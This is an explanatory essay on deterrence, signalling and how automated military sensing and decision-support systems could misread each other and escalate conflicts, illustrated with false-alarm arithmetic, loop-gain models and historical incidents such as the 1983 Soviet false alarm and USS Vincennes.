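# Machine-to-machine deterrence and miscalculation: how automated military systems could misread each other, and how to test for it

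## What deterrence and signalling are, and where machines now take part

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Until recently, people in one government made the threat and people in another weighed it. Militaries now use software to detect attacks, assess an opponent's intentions, and recommend or start a response. When two rival militaries do this, part of the exchange is between machines. The danger is miscalculation. One side's software may classify an ordinary act as an attack, or an enemy may deliberately cause that error, and the response may be force that no leader on either side wanted.

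Most of the vocabulary for judging that danger dates from the Cold War.

### Deterrence and signals

In *Deterrence and Perception*, an article from the winter of 1982–83, the political scientist Robert Jervis treated deterrence as a matter of what the opponent believes. He split the expected punishment into how much the opponent thinks it would hurt and how likely the opponent thinks it is. Put as an inequality, deterrence holds when p × C > G, where G is the gain the opponent expects from acting, C is the harm it expects from the punishment, and p is the probability it assigns to being punished. Suppose an attacker values seizing an island at 10 and expects a war over it to do 100 in harm. The attacker holds back if it thinks the chance of war is above one in ten. If it thinks the chance is only one in twenty, it goes ahead, even if the defender is certain to fight.

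Governments misjudge both what an opponent fears and whether a threat is credible. Theodore Roosevelt warned that he would send troops to Cuba if the fighting there affected American property. Both Cuban factions thought an American intervention would help them, so they began harassing Americans. Jervis suspected that misjudging an opponent's fears does less harm than misjudging credibility, though he admitted that scholars knew remarkably little about how governments judge credibility.

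They judge it largely from signals. A signal is an act or statement by which a state tries to tell an opponent what it intends or would do. A state that would never fight has good reason to claim it would, so words alone are weak evidence. Opponents believe a costly signal because a bluffer would find it too expensive or risky to send. Jervis made a similar distinction in 1970. The profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* says he contrasted signals sent "on the cheap" with indices, meaning behaviour too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake.

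Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader can sink costs by spending up front, for instance on mobilising troops. A leader can also tie hands by arranging a penalty that applies only if the leader backs down, such as voters' anger after a public threat. In Fearon's game model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon conceded that the model leaves a puzzle, because the logic that rules out bluffing does not hold in every real crisis.

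Machines entered deterrence theory as a way for states to tie their hands. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat is more credible when it leaves "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, lists giving a computer the authority to start a war among the tools that Schelling and others described. The usual example is Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching nuclear retaliation by computer. Reiter rejects this theory and argues that states avoid tying their hands because being dragged into the wrong war would be so harmful. If he is right, few governments will automate force just to make their threats credible. But his argument does not cover the more common motive for automation, which is that an incoming missile or hostile code leaves no time for a person to decide.

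### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph from the American research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because these thresholds depend on the participants' own views, one side can cross the other's without knowing it. Some escalation is deliberate, but the kinds that matter most for automated systems are unintended.

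Accidental escalation starts from an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a navigation error. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. Inadvertent escalation starts from a deliberate act that one side did not expect the other to see as escalatory. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target only because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation of the war.

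To prevent accidents, a military makes its equipment more reliable and its front-line procedures tighter. To prevent inadvertent escalation, it has to find out what the other side counts as crossing a line and explain its own lines. Threats don't help with either, because nobody chose to escalate. Some cases are mixed. In one that closely fits automated warning, a military deliberately responds to a report of an attack that never happened.

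Such incidents rarely end in war, according to CNAS (2024), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Few wars in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation, and leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. This record is a good reason for calm, and anyone who expects disaster from automation needs to account for it. But people can hold back only if they get the chance, so the record is much weaker evidence about an exchange in which software has already replied before a leader hears of the first shot.

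Speed also affects crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that it must. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, argues that secrecy further weakens this stability. The United States and China both classify the software in their autonomous weapons, so neither can easily tell whether the other's systems are for defence or attack. Where moving first also brings an advantage, Sacks places the two countries in what Jervis called a "doubly dangerous" world.

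### Who deters whom

In a 2020 essay, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, described four kinds of deterrence once machines take part: people deterring people, people deterring machines, machines deterring people, and machines deterring each other.

In the familiar case, people deter people. The United States kept a small garrison in West Berlin that could not have stopped a Soviet attack. Schelling argued that the garrison was valuable because its soldiers would probably die in one, which would make it very hard for American leaders to stay out. Soviet leaders could predict this because they had a fair idea of how Americans would react to the soldiers' deaths.

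If a captain turns a warship away from a defended zone to show restraint, an officer watching from the other side would probably recognise the restraint, but a program that scores ships by type, speed and distance may give the turn no weight. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, concluded that machines will likely be worse than people at understanding human signals, above all signals of de-escalation. That conclusion is a judgment from an exploratory study that drew partly on a wargame, not a measured error rate.

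As an example of machines deterring people, Sacks imagines unmanned vessels blockading crewed ships. The defender has programmed them to fire on any foreign craft that comes within a set distance, and has permanently switched them to autonomous mode. This ties the defender's hands, since no officer remains who might lose their nerve. Whether the blockade deters depends on how predictably the weapons behave and whether the attacker knows it. If they are predictable and the attacker understands this, the blockade works as a tripwire, which Sacks considers the most stable arrangement. If they are unpredictable but the attacker trusts the claims made for them, the defender is bluffing. If they are predictable but the attacker doesn't know it, the attacker has to guess. If they are unpredictable and the defender has also failed to convey how they will behave, neither side knows what will happen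 when the ships arrive.

When machines deter machines, no person on either side weighs the threat at the moment it matters, so "persuasion" is an odd word for what happens. Each system has a reaction rule, written or learned, that turns what it perceives into a response. A threat works on a program only if the program's designers wrote, or its training produced, a rule to back off when losses look likely. The other side can exploit that rule only if it knows about it. Governments still choose the rules and decide when to switch the systems on, and Jervis's inequality describes governments as well as it ever did. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, an article on nuclear deterrence, therefore seems to go too far when it argues that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply.

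### How much room a system leaves for people

A decision-support system is software that informs or advises people, who then decide. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and engages targets without further human action once activated.

Strategists describe the human role by its place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts with no human involvement. These labels describe modes of operation, so the same weapon can move between them. For example, a crew can set a ship's missile defences to respond fully automatically or keep a person on the loop who can intervene.

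The Sasakawa essay also describes how RAND classifies autonomous systems by whether they are only software or have a body that moves, and by whether they act at machine speed or slowly enough for people to take part.

| | Machine speed | Slow enough for people |
|---|---|---|
| **Software only** | Automatic defence against cyber or electronic attack; people out of the loop | Command systems that fuse data into one picture of the battlefield; people in the loop |
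| **Physical** | Missile defence, or the protection systems on armoured vehicles that shoot down anti-tank rockets; people on or out of the loop | Loitering weapons that search for a target, smart decoys, drone swarms, supply vehicles; people can stay in the loop |

Faster systems generally carry a greater risk of escalation, but there are many exceptions. A vehicle's protection system is very fast, but it only intercepts incoming rockets. An air-defence system is also defensive, yet it may mistake an airliner for a bomber. A cyber counterattack could escalate a conflict badly, depending on what it hits, even though it involves no moving weapon.

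Safety in the slower column depends on the people involved. Someone who cannot see why the software recommends a strike may have little choice but to go along. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) sensibly counts human judgment only when operators have adequate information, enough time, a real veto and records that investigators can trace.

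### What the United States and China use in 2026

Air and missile defence has been automated the longest. The US Navy's Aegis system has been at sea since the 1980s and has an automatic mode. In cyber defence, attackers' tools already work at machine speed, so defenders let software react without waiting for human approval. Militaries publish little about these systems, so outsiders cannot say how far the software goes beyond blocking hostile traffic.

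The bigger change since 2020 has come in decision support. According to the Sasakawa essay, neither the United States nor China had then deployed autonomous fighting systems forward on a large scale. By 2026 the US military had planned a war with the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir develops from a 2010s project for sifting surveillance video. Maven's three core functions are generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage after a strike, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. Without Maven, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of buildings that forces must not hit, specialists pair targets with weapons, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into orders. Maven compresses several of these stages. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces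 in the Middle East, said his planners can do hours or days of work in seconds.

Defense Department policy still requires people to select every target. Fudan University reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said forces used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. If people selected every one, they averaged about 340 a day.

The system has also spread well beyond one command. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 personnel now use it. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton (2026) quotes an official who says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems. A single shared picture has obvious advantages for a commander, but it probably also leaves fewer separate systems to check Maven against when it gets something wrong.

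Language models, the technology behind chatbots, have moved onto classified networks. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to run their models on its networks for highly sensitive information. Adoption of GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, has been very fast, though the usage figures are hard to reconcile. Fudan University gives 1.3 million users in total over the first five months, while The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports 1.5 million daily users by June, which may be a cumulative count.

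We can infer little about what a model does from its presence on a classified network. Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven during the Iran war, but Defense One concluded that it was an add-on that helped coordinate other modules and simplified the operator's tasks, and did not itself recommend targets. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and in August a federal judge permanently blocked the label (Prior, 2026, *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir*).

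Official policy favours speed. The department's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 set up seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network, which applies AI to campaign planning, battle management and decision support. A later Navy strategy adopts the view, from the department's wider AI strategy, that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning an imperfect fit between what a system does and what its users intend. The Navy also wants warships to carry language models that keep working when jamming cuts communications. Its key measure of success is the time from capturing new data to producing a military effect, so pausing to check makes the result worse on that measure.

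The administration asked Congress to raise the budget of the Pentagon's working group on autonomy from $225 million to $55 billion for fiscal year 2027. A request that large suggests that the balance between machines advising and machines acting may shift.

The best public evidence on China concerns what its military wants to buy. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. These included requests for decision support at every level, from forecasting political unrest to tracking ships and submarines. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Chinese planners also hope such software will make up for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps.

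These documents are limited evidence. They leave out classified purchases and include no major weapons. Most involve small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which looks more like experimentation than deployment. Probasco and colleagues also chose not to count requests by category, because many cover several tasks or give too little detail.

Still, some of the Chinese military's requests bear directly on signalling. It wants software that takes in news, social media and business data and helps senior leaders interpret world events. Probasco and colleagues warn that this could complicate established ways of signalling and controlling escalation. An American statement or naval exercise might reach Chinese leaders only after a model has summarised it and predicted what comes next. The military also asked for tools to make and detect deepfakes, so it evidently expects some of this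 public material to be fake.

There is no publicly known case of two states' automated systems escalating against each other. RAND points to precedents in which autonomous systems engaged friendly or civilian targets by mistake, but these errors require only one side's machine. Most military AI systems in use in 2026 advise people, so an exchange between rivals would normally still pass through a person on each side. The main exceptions are missile defence, where the automatic response is usually aimed at the incoming weapon, and cyber defence, where two programs could attack each other without anyone outside the two militaries finding out.

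## How two automated systems can misread each other, step by step

There is no public case of two states' automated systems escalating against each other, so anyone judging the risk has to reason about how it could happen. One way is to follow a single act through both sides' systems.

In this hypothetical example, a frigate is guarding a disputed reef when a rival state's uncrewed patrol aircraft flies towards it. The captain has the crew point the ship's fire-control radar, which guides missiles and guns, at the aircraft as a warning to keep its distance. A receiver on the aircraft detects the beam. The aircraft's software then classifies the beam, infers what the ship intends and applies a reaction rule to choose a reply, which the frigate's software has to interpret. Two real radar incidents and several published programs for guessing an aircraft's intent give a fair idea of where this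 process can fail.

### From the captain's order to the aircraft's receiver

The captain's message contains both a threat ("keep coming and I may fire") and a reassurance ("turn away and I won't"), but a radar beam conveys only the threat. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* counts both among the conditions of deterrence, because an opponent needs reassurance that the threat will lapse if it complies.

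Even the threat is ambiguous. Crews point a fire-control radar at a target immediately before firing, according to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Regarding the incident of an ROK naval vessel directing its fire-control radar* (2019). Until a missile leaves the ship, the beam is the same whether the captain intends to warn or to shoot, so a better receiver won't solve the problem. The warning has force partly because pointing the radar is also the first step in firing.

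A receiver can usually tell a ship's fire-control radar from its search radar, because the search radar's beam sweeps past as it rotates, while the fire-control radar's beam stays on its target. Telling the two apart is harder with fighters, because one radar generally has both a search mode and a fire-control mode, as Naval News' *Japan Protests After Chinese J-15 Figthers Lock Radar on JASDF Jets* explains.

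Governments can still disagree about whether there was a radar beam at all. On 20 December 2018 a Japanese patrol aircraft was photographing a South Korean destroyer in the Sea of Japan when, by Japan's account, the destroyer's fire-control radar hit it several times. Japanese specialists matched the signal's frequency, intensity and waveform to a radar the destroyer carried. Naval Today's *Japan releases footage of South Korean destroyer's radar lock-on* reported South Korea's denial that the ship had aimed its radar at the aircraft. Japan offered to compare its recordings with the radar's specifications and records of use, but South Korea refused. Japan ended the talks a month after the incident with the question unsettled.

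The aircraft's crew had called the destroyer on three radio frequencies and got no answer. South Korea later explained that the ship's equipment could not receive one of the three, and that its operator had misheard the call as "Korea coast". Both countries were American allies, the weather was clear, and people were involved at every step.

### Putting a name to what the sensor found

Next, software has to classify what the sensor picked up. The main weakness at this step is the training data. In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) built a program that sorts aircraft into eight types by their movements and radar reflections. They found no public recordings to train it on, so they simulated 500 flights of each type. The program named the correct type 88% of the time on this simulated data.

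The simulation's limits show how artificial such data can be. Its airliners fly at 75 to 105 metres per second, or at most about 380 kilometres an hour, the same speed range as its bombers. Real airliners cruise at more than twice that speed. Judged by speed and altitude alone, an airliner in normal cruise would fit the limits for a fighter or a missile but not those for an airliner. The program also uses the strength of the radar reflection, which might prevent this error. It is a research prototype, and a military with its own recordings can do better, but outsiders cannot check how much better.

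Unfamiliar objects cause a further problem. Eckersley (2018), in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, warned that image classifiers behave unpredictably when shown something absent from their training, and that they estimate their own certainty badly. Bhutia and colleagues tried to deal with uncertainty directly. When their program's component classifiers disagree, it assigns the conflicting belief to a group of possible types, such as "one of these two", instead of forcing a choice. This is an improvement, but it works only if the components disagree, and they may well agree on the wrong answer if they all learned from the same unrealistic flights.

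### Guessing what the other side intends

Identifying an object does not reveal what its commander wants. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* notes that President Kennedy's central question in the Cuban missile crisis was how far the Soviet Union would go, which counting missiles could not answer. An automated system has to estimate something like resolve from speed, heading and emissions.

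*Air Combat Intention Recognition with Incomplete Information* (Xia, Chen and Fang, 2023) describes a program that assigns an enemy fighter one of seven intentions: attack, defence, surveillance, penetration, feint, reconnaissance or electromagnetic interference. The list doesn't include warning, so the program will label a pilot who flies close to warn someone off as something else, quite possibly as an attacker.

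The program drew its rules from 24 simulated examples. Its ten inputs include whether the fighter's radars are on, but the radar settings were the least informative inputs in those examples. Xia and colleagues then tested the program on one approaching fighter, 92 kilometres away. It labelled the fighter an attacker based on its distance, speed, heading and bearing, and the state of its radar played no part. A program like this could therefore miss a message that a captain tried to send by radar.

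A second formula then changed the label from "attack" to "feint", which Xia and colleagues present as correcting a misjudgment. The formula needs values for the enemy pilot's aggressiveness and the fighter's motivation. Nobody knew either value, so the researchers entered 0.5 for both. The score came to 0.41, below the 0.5 threshold for a tendency to attack. The new label depended on those guesses. With both values at 0.5 and the other settings unchanged, no speed or acceleration could have raised the score above about 0.46. With both at 1, the same flight would have scored 0.51 and kept the label "attack".

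Bhutia and colleagues report 93% accuracy in identifying intent, but their simulation defines an aircraft as attacking whenever it points at one's own aircraft and closes the distance. The 93% therefore mostly measures how well the program recovers that geometric rule. A pilot approaching an unknown aircraft to identify it would also count as attacking under this rule.

More data would only partly help. Militaries may have excellent recordings of routine encounters, but there have been few crises between major powers, and even fewer have ended in war. Recordings also don't show the opponent's true intention. Someone has to label it afterwards, and the argument between Japan and South Korea suggests how hard that can be.

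### The reply, and how it looks from the frigate

Suppose the patrol aircraft is programmed to jam a hostile ship's fire-control radar and call for armed support if the radar tracks it for five seconds. This rule would be sensible in a war, but may be the right rule in the wrong situation near a disputed reef in peacetime. *Just Security* considers that kind of mismatch as great a danger as ill intent. The rule doesn't account for whether the ship has done this before, whether an exercise is under way, or whether anyone has sent an explanation.

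Militaries often explain their actions poorly. On 6 December 2025, Chinese fighters from the carrier *Liaoning* intermittently aimed their radar at Japanese F-15s in two episodes, the longer lasting about half an hour. A Chinese warship had radioed that flight training was about to start, but according to Japan Ministry of Defense (2025), the message did not give the scale of the training or the airspace. China rejected Japan's complaint and told it to stop "slandering and smearing", Newsday reported. A person can get some information from a vague radio message, but an automated rule with no input for messages cannot use it. The Japanese pilots carried on with their mission and, by Japan's account, did not turn their own radars on the Chinese aircraft. A rule that replied every ten seconds would have produced 180 responses in half an hour, any of which could have differed from what the pilots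 did.

Governments may also set reaction rules without considering accuracy. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which leaders tighten the red lines coded into their drone fleets to look tough during negotiations. One side's automatic counterattack then crosses the other's red line, and backing down looks weak to voters at home. The scenario ends in a global war that kills almost everyone. Nothing close to this has been observed, but it is plausible that leaders would be tempted to tighten a rule for show.

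Back at the reef, the aircraft jams the frigate's radar. The people who wrote the aircraft's rule would call this self-protection. But the frigate's software detects a hostile aircraft that is still approaching and has just jammed the radar the ship would use to shoot it down, which is how an attack might begin. The captain knows the ship was using its radar only as a warning, and so has no innocent explanation for the jamming. If the frigate's own rule now calls for a warning shot, both sides will believe they are responding to the other.

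The 2018 dispute followed this pattern. Japan complained about the radar, and South Korea demanded an apology for what it called a threateningly low flight. Japan replied that the aircraft had stayed about 150 metres up and 500 metres away, and that South Korea had not objected to three similar flights past the same destroyer that year. About five weeks after the incident, South Korea said another Japanese aircraft had made a low pass, which it called "an apparent provocation", according to Defense News' *Accusations fly between South Korea and Japan over threatening aircraft maneuvers* (2019).

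Learning that a machine had ordered the jamming might not calm the captain. *Just Security* cites research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving of errors by AI-directed systems than of human errors, and may retaliate to punish a rival for delegating the decision to a machine.

### Why restraint is harder to read than a threat

The way engineers build these classifiers makes RAND's judgment about machines and de-escalation plausible.

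Restraint is often harder for sensors to detect than a threat, because sensors detect events. Threats tend to be events, such as a radar coming on or a ship changing course, while restraint often consists of something not happening. If the frigate's captain relents and switches the radar off, the aircraft's receiver stops picking up the signal. The same would happen if the radar had failed, or if the ship had gone silent to attack using other sensors. People face the same ambiguity, but they can ask, or can recall that this captain backed off last time.

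Xia and colleagues describe three sets of intention labels from earlier research, two of which include "retreat". Their own list of seven does not, so a fighter heading home must get a different label. None of the four sets has a label for holding back.

Programs that accumulate evidence can also be slow to lower their estimate that an opponent is hostile. The one by Bhutia and colleagues combines each new reading with its running estimate. In the simplest case, it multiplies the two and rescales the result so that the probabilities add to one. Suppose it has put the probability of hostility at 95%, and the opponent then eases off, so that each new reading favours non-hostile by 60% to 40%. After one such reading the probability of hostility is still about 93%, and it takes eight in a row to bring it below half. Bhutia and colleagues anticipated this problem and made the program start afresh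 when a new reading differs sharply enough from the old estimate. This helps when the opponent turns away abruptly, but a nervous commander might prefer to stand down gradually, which is less likely to trigger the restart.

Designers also have good reason to fear a missed attack more than a needless alert, so they will set thresholds that require little evidence to raise an alarm and a lot to cancel it.

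Some de-escalation is easy to detect, though. An aircraft that turns round and leaves is no longer pointing at the other side and closing in, so the program by Bhutia and colleagues would tend to class it as non-hostile. It would do so every time, without the anger or wounded pride that might affect a person's judgment. The hard cases are mostly those where restraint means waiting or depends on a promise about what happens next.

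### Illustration 1: false alarms

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in only 0.1% of the checks it makes when there is no attack. Suppose also that an attack is under way in one check out of 10,000. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any system that looks for something rare.

In a million checks there will be 100 real attacks, and the system will detect 99 of them. In the other 999,900 checks it will give about 1,000 false alarms. So 99 alarms out of roughly 1,099 are right, or about 9%:

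P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

An operator who hears that the system is "99% accurate" may well assume that an alarm is 99% certain to mean an attack. The alarm actually raises the chance of attack from 0.01% to 9%, which easily justifies checking again but is a poor basis for firing.

The chance that an alarm is right depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand. In a serious crisis, the chance of an attack might be one in 100, and the same alarm would then be right about 91% of the time. This is the best argument for trusting warning systems more as tension rises. But tension also changes what the sensors pick up, because forces on both sides disperse, mobilise and switch on radars they normally leave off. If the false-alarm rate rose to 2% in that crisis, an alarm would be right only a third of the time. Nobody can measure these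 rates in advance, because the data would have to come from serious crises, which everybody hopes to avoid.

The usual remedy is to check a second sensor. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, two alarms together are right about 99% of the time. But the sensors can easily lose that independence. Suppose the first alarm leads a government to put its forces on alert, the opponent responds by raising its own readiness, and the second sensor detects this. An opponent planning to attack would show these preparations, say, 99% of the time, but one with no such plan, frightened by the alert, might show them 90% of the time. Because the preparations are almost as likely either way, detecting them raises the chance of attack from 9% to only about 10%, while software that treats the second sensor as independent will report 99%.

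*The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), written by three American officers, describes a fictional war caused by this kind of error. After a collision at sea, a Chinese advisory system automatically starts cyber, logistics and power preparations, and at 04:47 its American counterpart reports them. American headquarters begin to confer. At 05:05 the Chinese system reports a surge in American military communications, which is largely Americans discussing the first report. The Americans then order a show of force to deter an attack, and the Chinese system assesses it as preparation for one. At 05:20, 33 minutes after the first report, Chinese leaders authorise a strike. People approve every use of force in the story, and almost everything they are told is true, but they mistake the effects of their own precautions for new evidence.

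### Illustration 2: loop gain

A misreading matters more if each reply is larger than the act that provoked it. Loop gain is the factor by which force grows in one full round of action and reply. It equals the product of the two sides' responses, each measured as a multiple of the act it answers.

If each side answers with 0.9 times the force it detects, the gain over a full round is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each round is about a fifth smaller than the one before, and the exchange dies out. If one side's sensors overstate the other's force by 30%, the gain becomes 0.81 × 1.3 ≈ 1.05, and the exchange grows. A calibration error is enough to cause this growth, even though both programs still answer with less force than they detect. In this example, the exchange grows once the overstatement exceeds about 23%.

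| How each side responds | Loop gain | Result | At one round a day | At one round every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer at 0.9 | 0.81 | Falls to a tenth in 11 rounds | 11 days | Under two minutes |
| Both answer at 0.9, but one overstates by 30% | 1.05 | Grows tenfold in 45 rounds | About six weeks | Seven and a half minutes |
| Both answer at 1.2 | 1.44 | Grows tenfold in 7 rounds | A week | About a minute |

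Faster exchanges give people less time to notice an escalation, though the gain stays the same. Even at a gain of 1.44, governments trading replies once a day have a week to see where things are heading. At one round every ten seconds, an officer called to the screen might arrive after the tenfold increase.

A harmless version of this happened on Amazon in April 2011. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes how two booksellers' pricing programs drove up the price of an out-of-print biology text. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, evidently to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspected that bordeebook didn't own the book and wanted to cover the cost of buying a copy if anyone ordered one.

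The two factors multiply to about 1.268, so the price rose by roughly 27% a day. At that rate, $135 becomes $23.7 million in just over seven weeks. The price reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97.

Each program worked as designed and had perfect information about the other's price, so the runaway required no misperception. Profnath's program was designed to undercut the other, and anyone who examined it alone would have seen a rule that lowers prices. The case is a limited guide to weapons because the programs had no sensors to fool and no budget to exhaust, and the sellers could undo everything by typing in a new price. Eckersley similarly argues that finance and communications can generally recover from larger cascades, such as the stock-market crash of 2010, but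 that a cascade among weapons may be irreversible.

### Richardson's arms-race model

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of numerical weather forecasting, put the same idea into equations in the 1930s to describe arms races. If x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, a and b measure how much the cost of its own arms restrains each side, and g and h represent grievances that would make each side arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The arms race runs away when kl is greater than ab. The ratio (k/a) × (l/b) therefore corresponds to the loop gain, and the threshold is again 1.

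The grievance terms can sustain an exchange even when its gain is below 1, where multiplication alone would make it fade to nothing. Suppose each side responds with 0.9 times the force it detects, plus one unit every round regardless of what the other does. Both sides then settle at ten units. Two automated systems could keep up steady harassment in this way without escalating out of control.

The model leaves out a great deal, including deterrence. In its basic form, more force on one side always produces more on the other and never persuades either to back down. Force also changes smoothly, whereas real escalation tends to come in jumps, such as the first sinking of a ship. The model assumes that both sides know each other's true strength and react at once, so misperception (such as the 30% error above) and delay have to be added separately. It also lets force grow without limit, although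 real forces run out of ammunition.

Richardson described his equations as showing what people would do if they did not stop to think. Leaving out judgment is a serious weakness in a theory of governments, but much less of one in a model of two systems that follow fixed reaction rules, because those systems exercise no judgment. But a learned system trained to anticipate its opponent's reply might hold back to avoid a spiral, or might strike early because it predicts one, and Richardson's equations cannot show which.

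## Past cases in which people or machines misread a threat

Militaries have actually made most of the mistakes in the fictional reef encounter. This section covers four cases: a Soviet false alarm in 1983, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, American Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003, and a Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded in 2026. The same five questions apply to each: what the sensors or sources picked up, what people or software concluded from it, who could stop the response, how long they had, and what stopped it or failed to.

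| | Soviet warning centre, 1983 | USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | Patriot batteries, 2003 | Chinese ship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Picked up** | Sunlight on high clouds | An airliner climbing on a commercial route | A British Tornado, then a US Navy Hornet | Intelligence about a cargo manifest |
| **Concluded** | Five American nuclear missiles | An Iranian fighter diving to attack | Incoming enemy missiles | Parts for nuclear weapons |
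| **Who could stop it** | The duty officer, then his superiors | The captain | The battery crews and their headquarters | The analyst, readers of the report, commanders |
| **Time available** | Minutes | Under four minutes | About a minute for the Tornado | Not public |
| **Outcome** | The duty officer reported a false alarm | 290 people died | Three airmen died | Officials checked the report and called off the boarding |

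### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Within minutes it reported four more and rated the warning highly reliable. The data came from Oko, a new network of satellites that watched American missile fields for the heat of a launch. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm.

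He was right. The satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Oko's designers had tried to prevent this by having the satellites view the missile fields from a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space instead of the bright Earth. But around the autumn equinox the sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up in a way the designers hadn't allowed for.

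Petrov explained his decision in interviews years later. He had learned in training that an American first strike would be enormous, so five missiles seemed too few. He distrusted the satellites because he thought the military had rushed them into service. The specialists who monitored the satellite's pictures couldn't see a missile. He still put the odds of a real attack at about 50-50.

Only one of these reasons, the missing picture, came from the warning system itself. The argument from five missiles depended on an assumption about how a nuclear war would start, which was not part of Oko's software because the software was built to detect launches. The argument was good but not conclusive, because Soviet leaders at the time feared a small surprise strike on their command posts, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that they thought could carry one out. If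 a military wrote Petrov's reasoning into a reaction rule that dismissed every small attack as an error, an enemy who learned of the rule could make its attack small enough to be dismissed.

A missile launched from the United States takes about half an hour to reach Russia. Petrov judged the alarm false after roughly five minutes, before ground radars could have detected any missiles, and then had to wait for the radars to confirm that none were coming.

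Popular accounts may exaggerate when they say that Petrov saved the world. He had no authority to launch anything. His task was to tell his superiors what he thought the alarm meant, and they would have reported to the country's leaders. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that the Soviet Union would never have considered using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single system's warning. Russia has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Soviet Union did have ground radars to check the satellites' warnings. But Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were terrible. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, his superiors might have raised the alert level and American intelligence might have noticed, though nobody can say what would have followed.

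### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

In the Soviet case a person corrected a false sensor reading, but on 3 July 1988 people misread the threat even though the sensor was right.

The USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai. The flight left from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and the Iranian air force. About seven minutes after takeoff, the cruiser shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

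The Navy's investigators later examined the ship's data recordings, which showed that Aegis had tracked an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending a civilian identification code. But the crew had told Captain Will Rogers that it was an F-14 fighter, descending and gaining speed.

The mistake about the airliner's identity probably began when one operator reported a military code. The investigators thought he had left his equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner took off, so it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. Once the word "F-14" had spread through the control room, people began reporting that the aircraft was descending when it wasn't. The investigators blamed stress and expectation, saying crew members had unconsciously fitted the data to a scenario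 they had in mind.

The large screens showed where an aircraft was but not its altitude. To find out whether it was climbing, someone had to read a number from a small display, wait, and read it again. The correct data was available throughout, but using it took time and attention during a gun battle.

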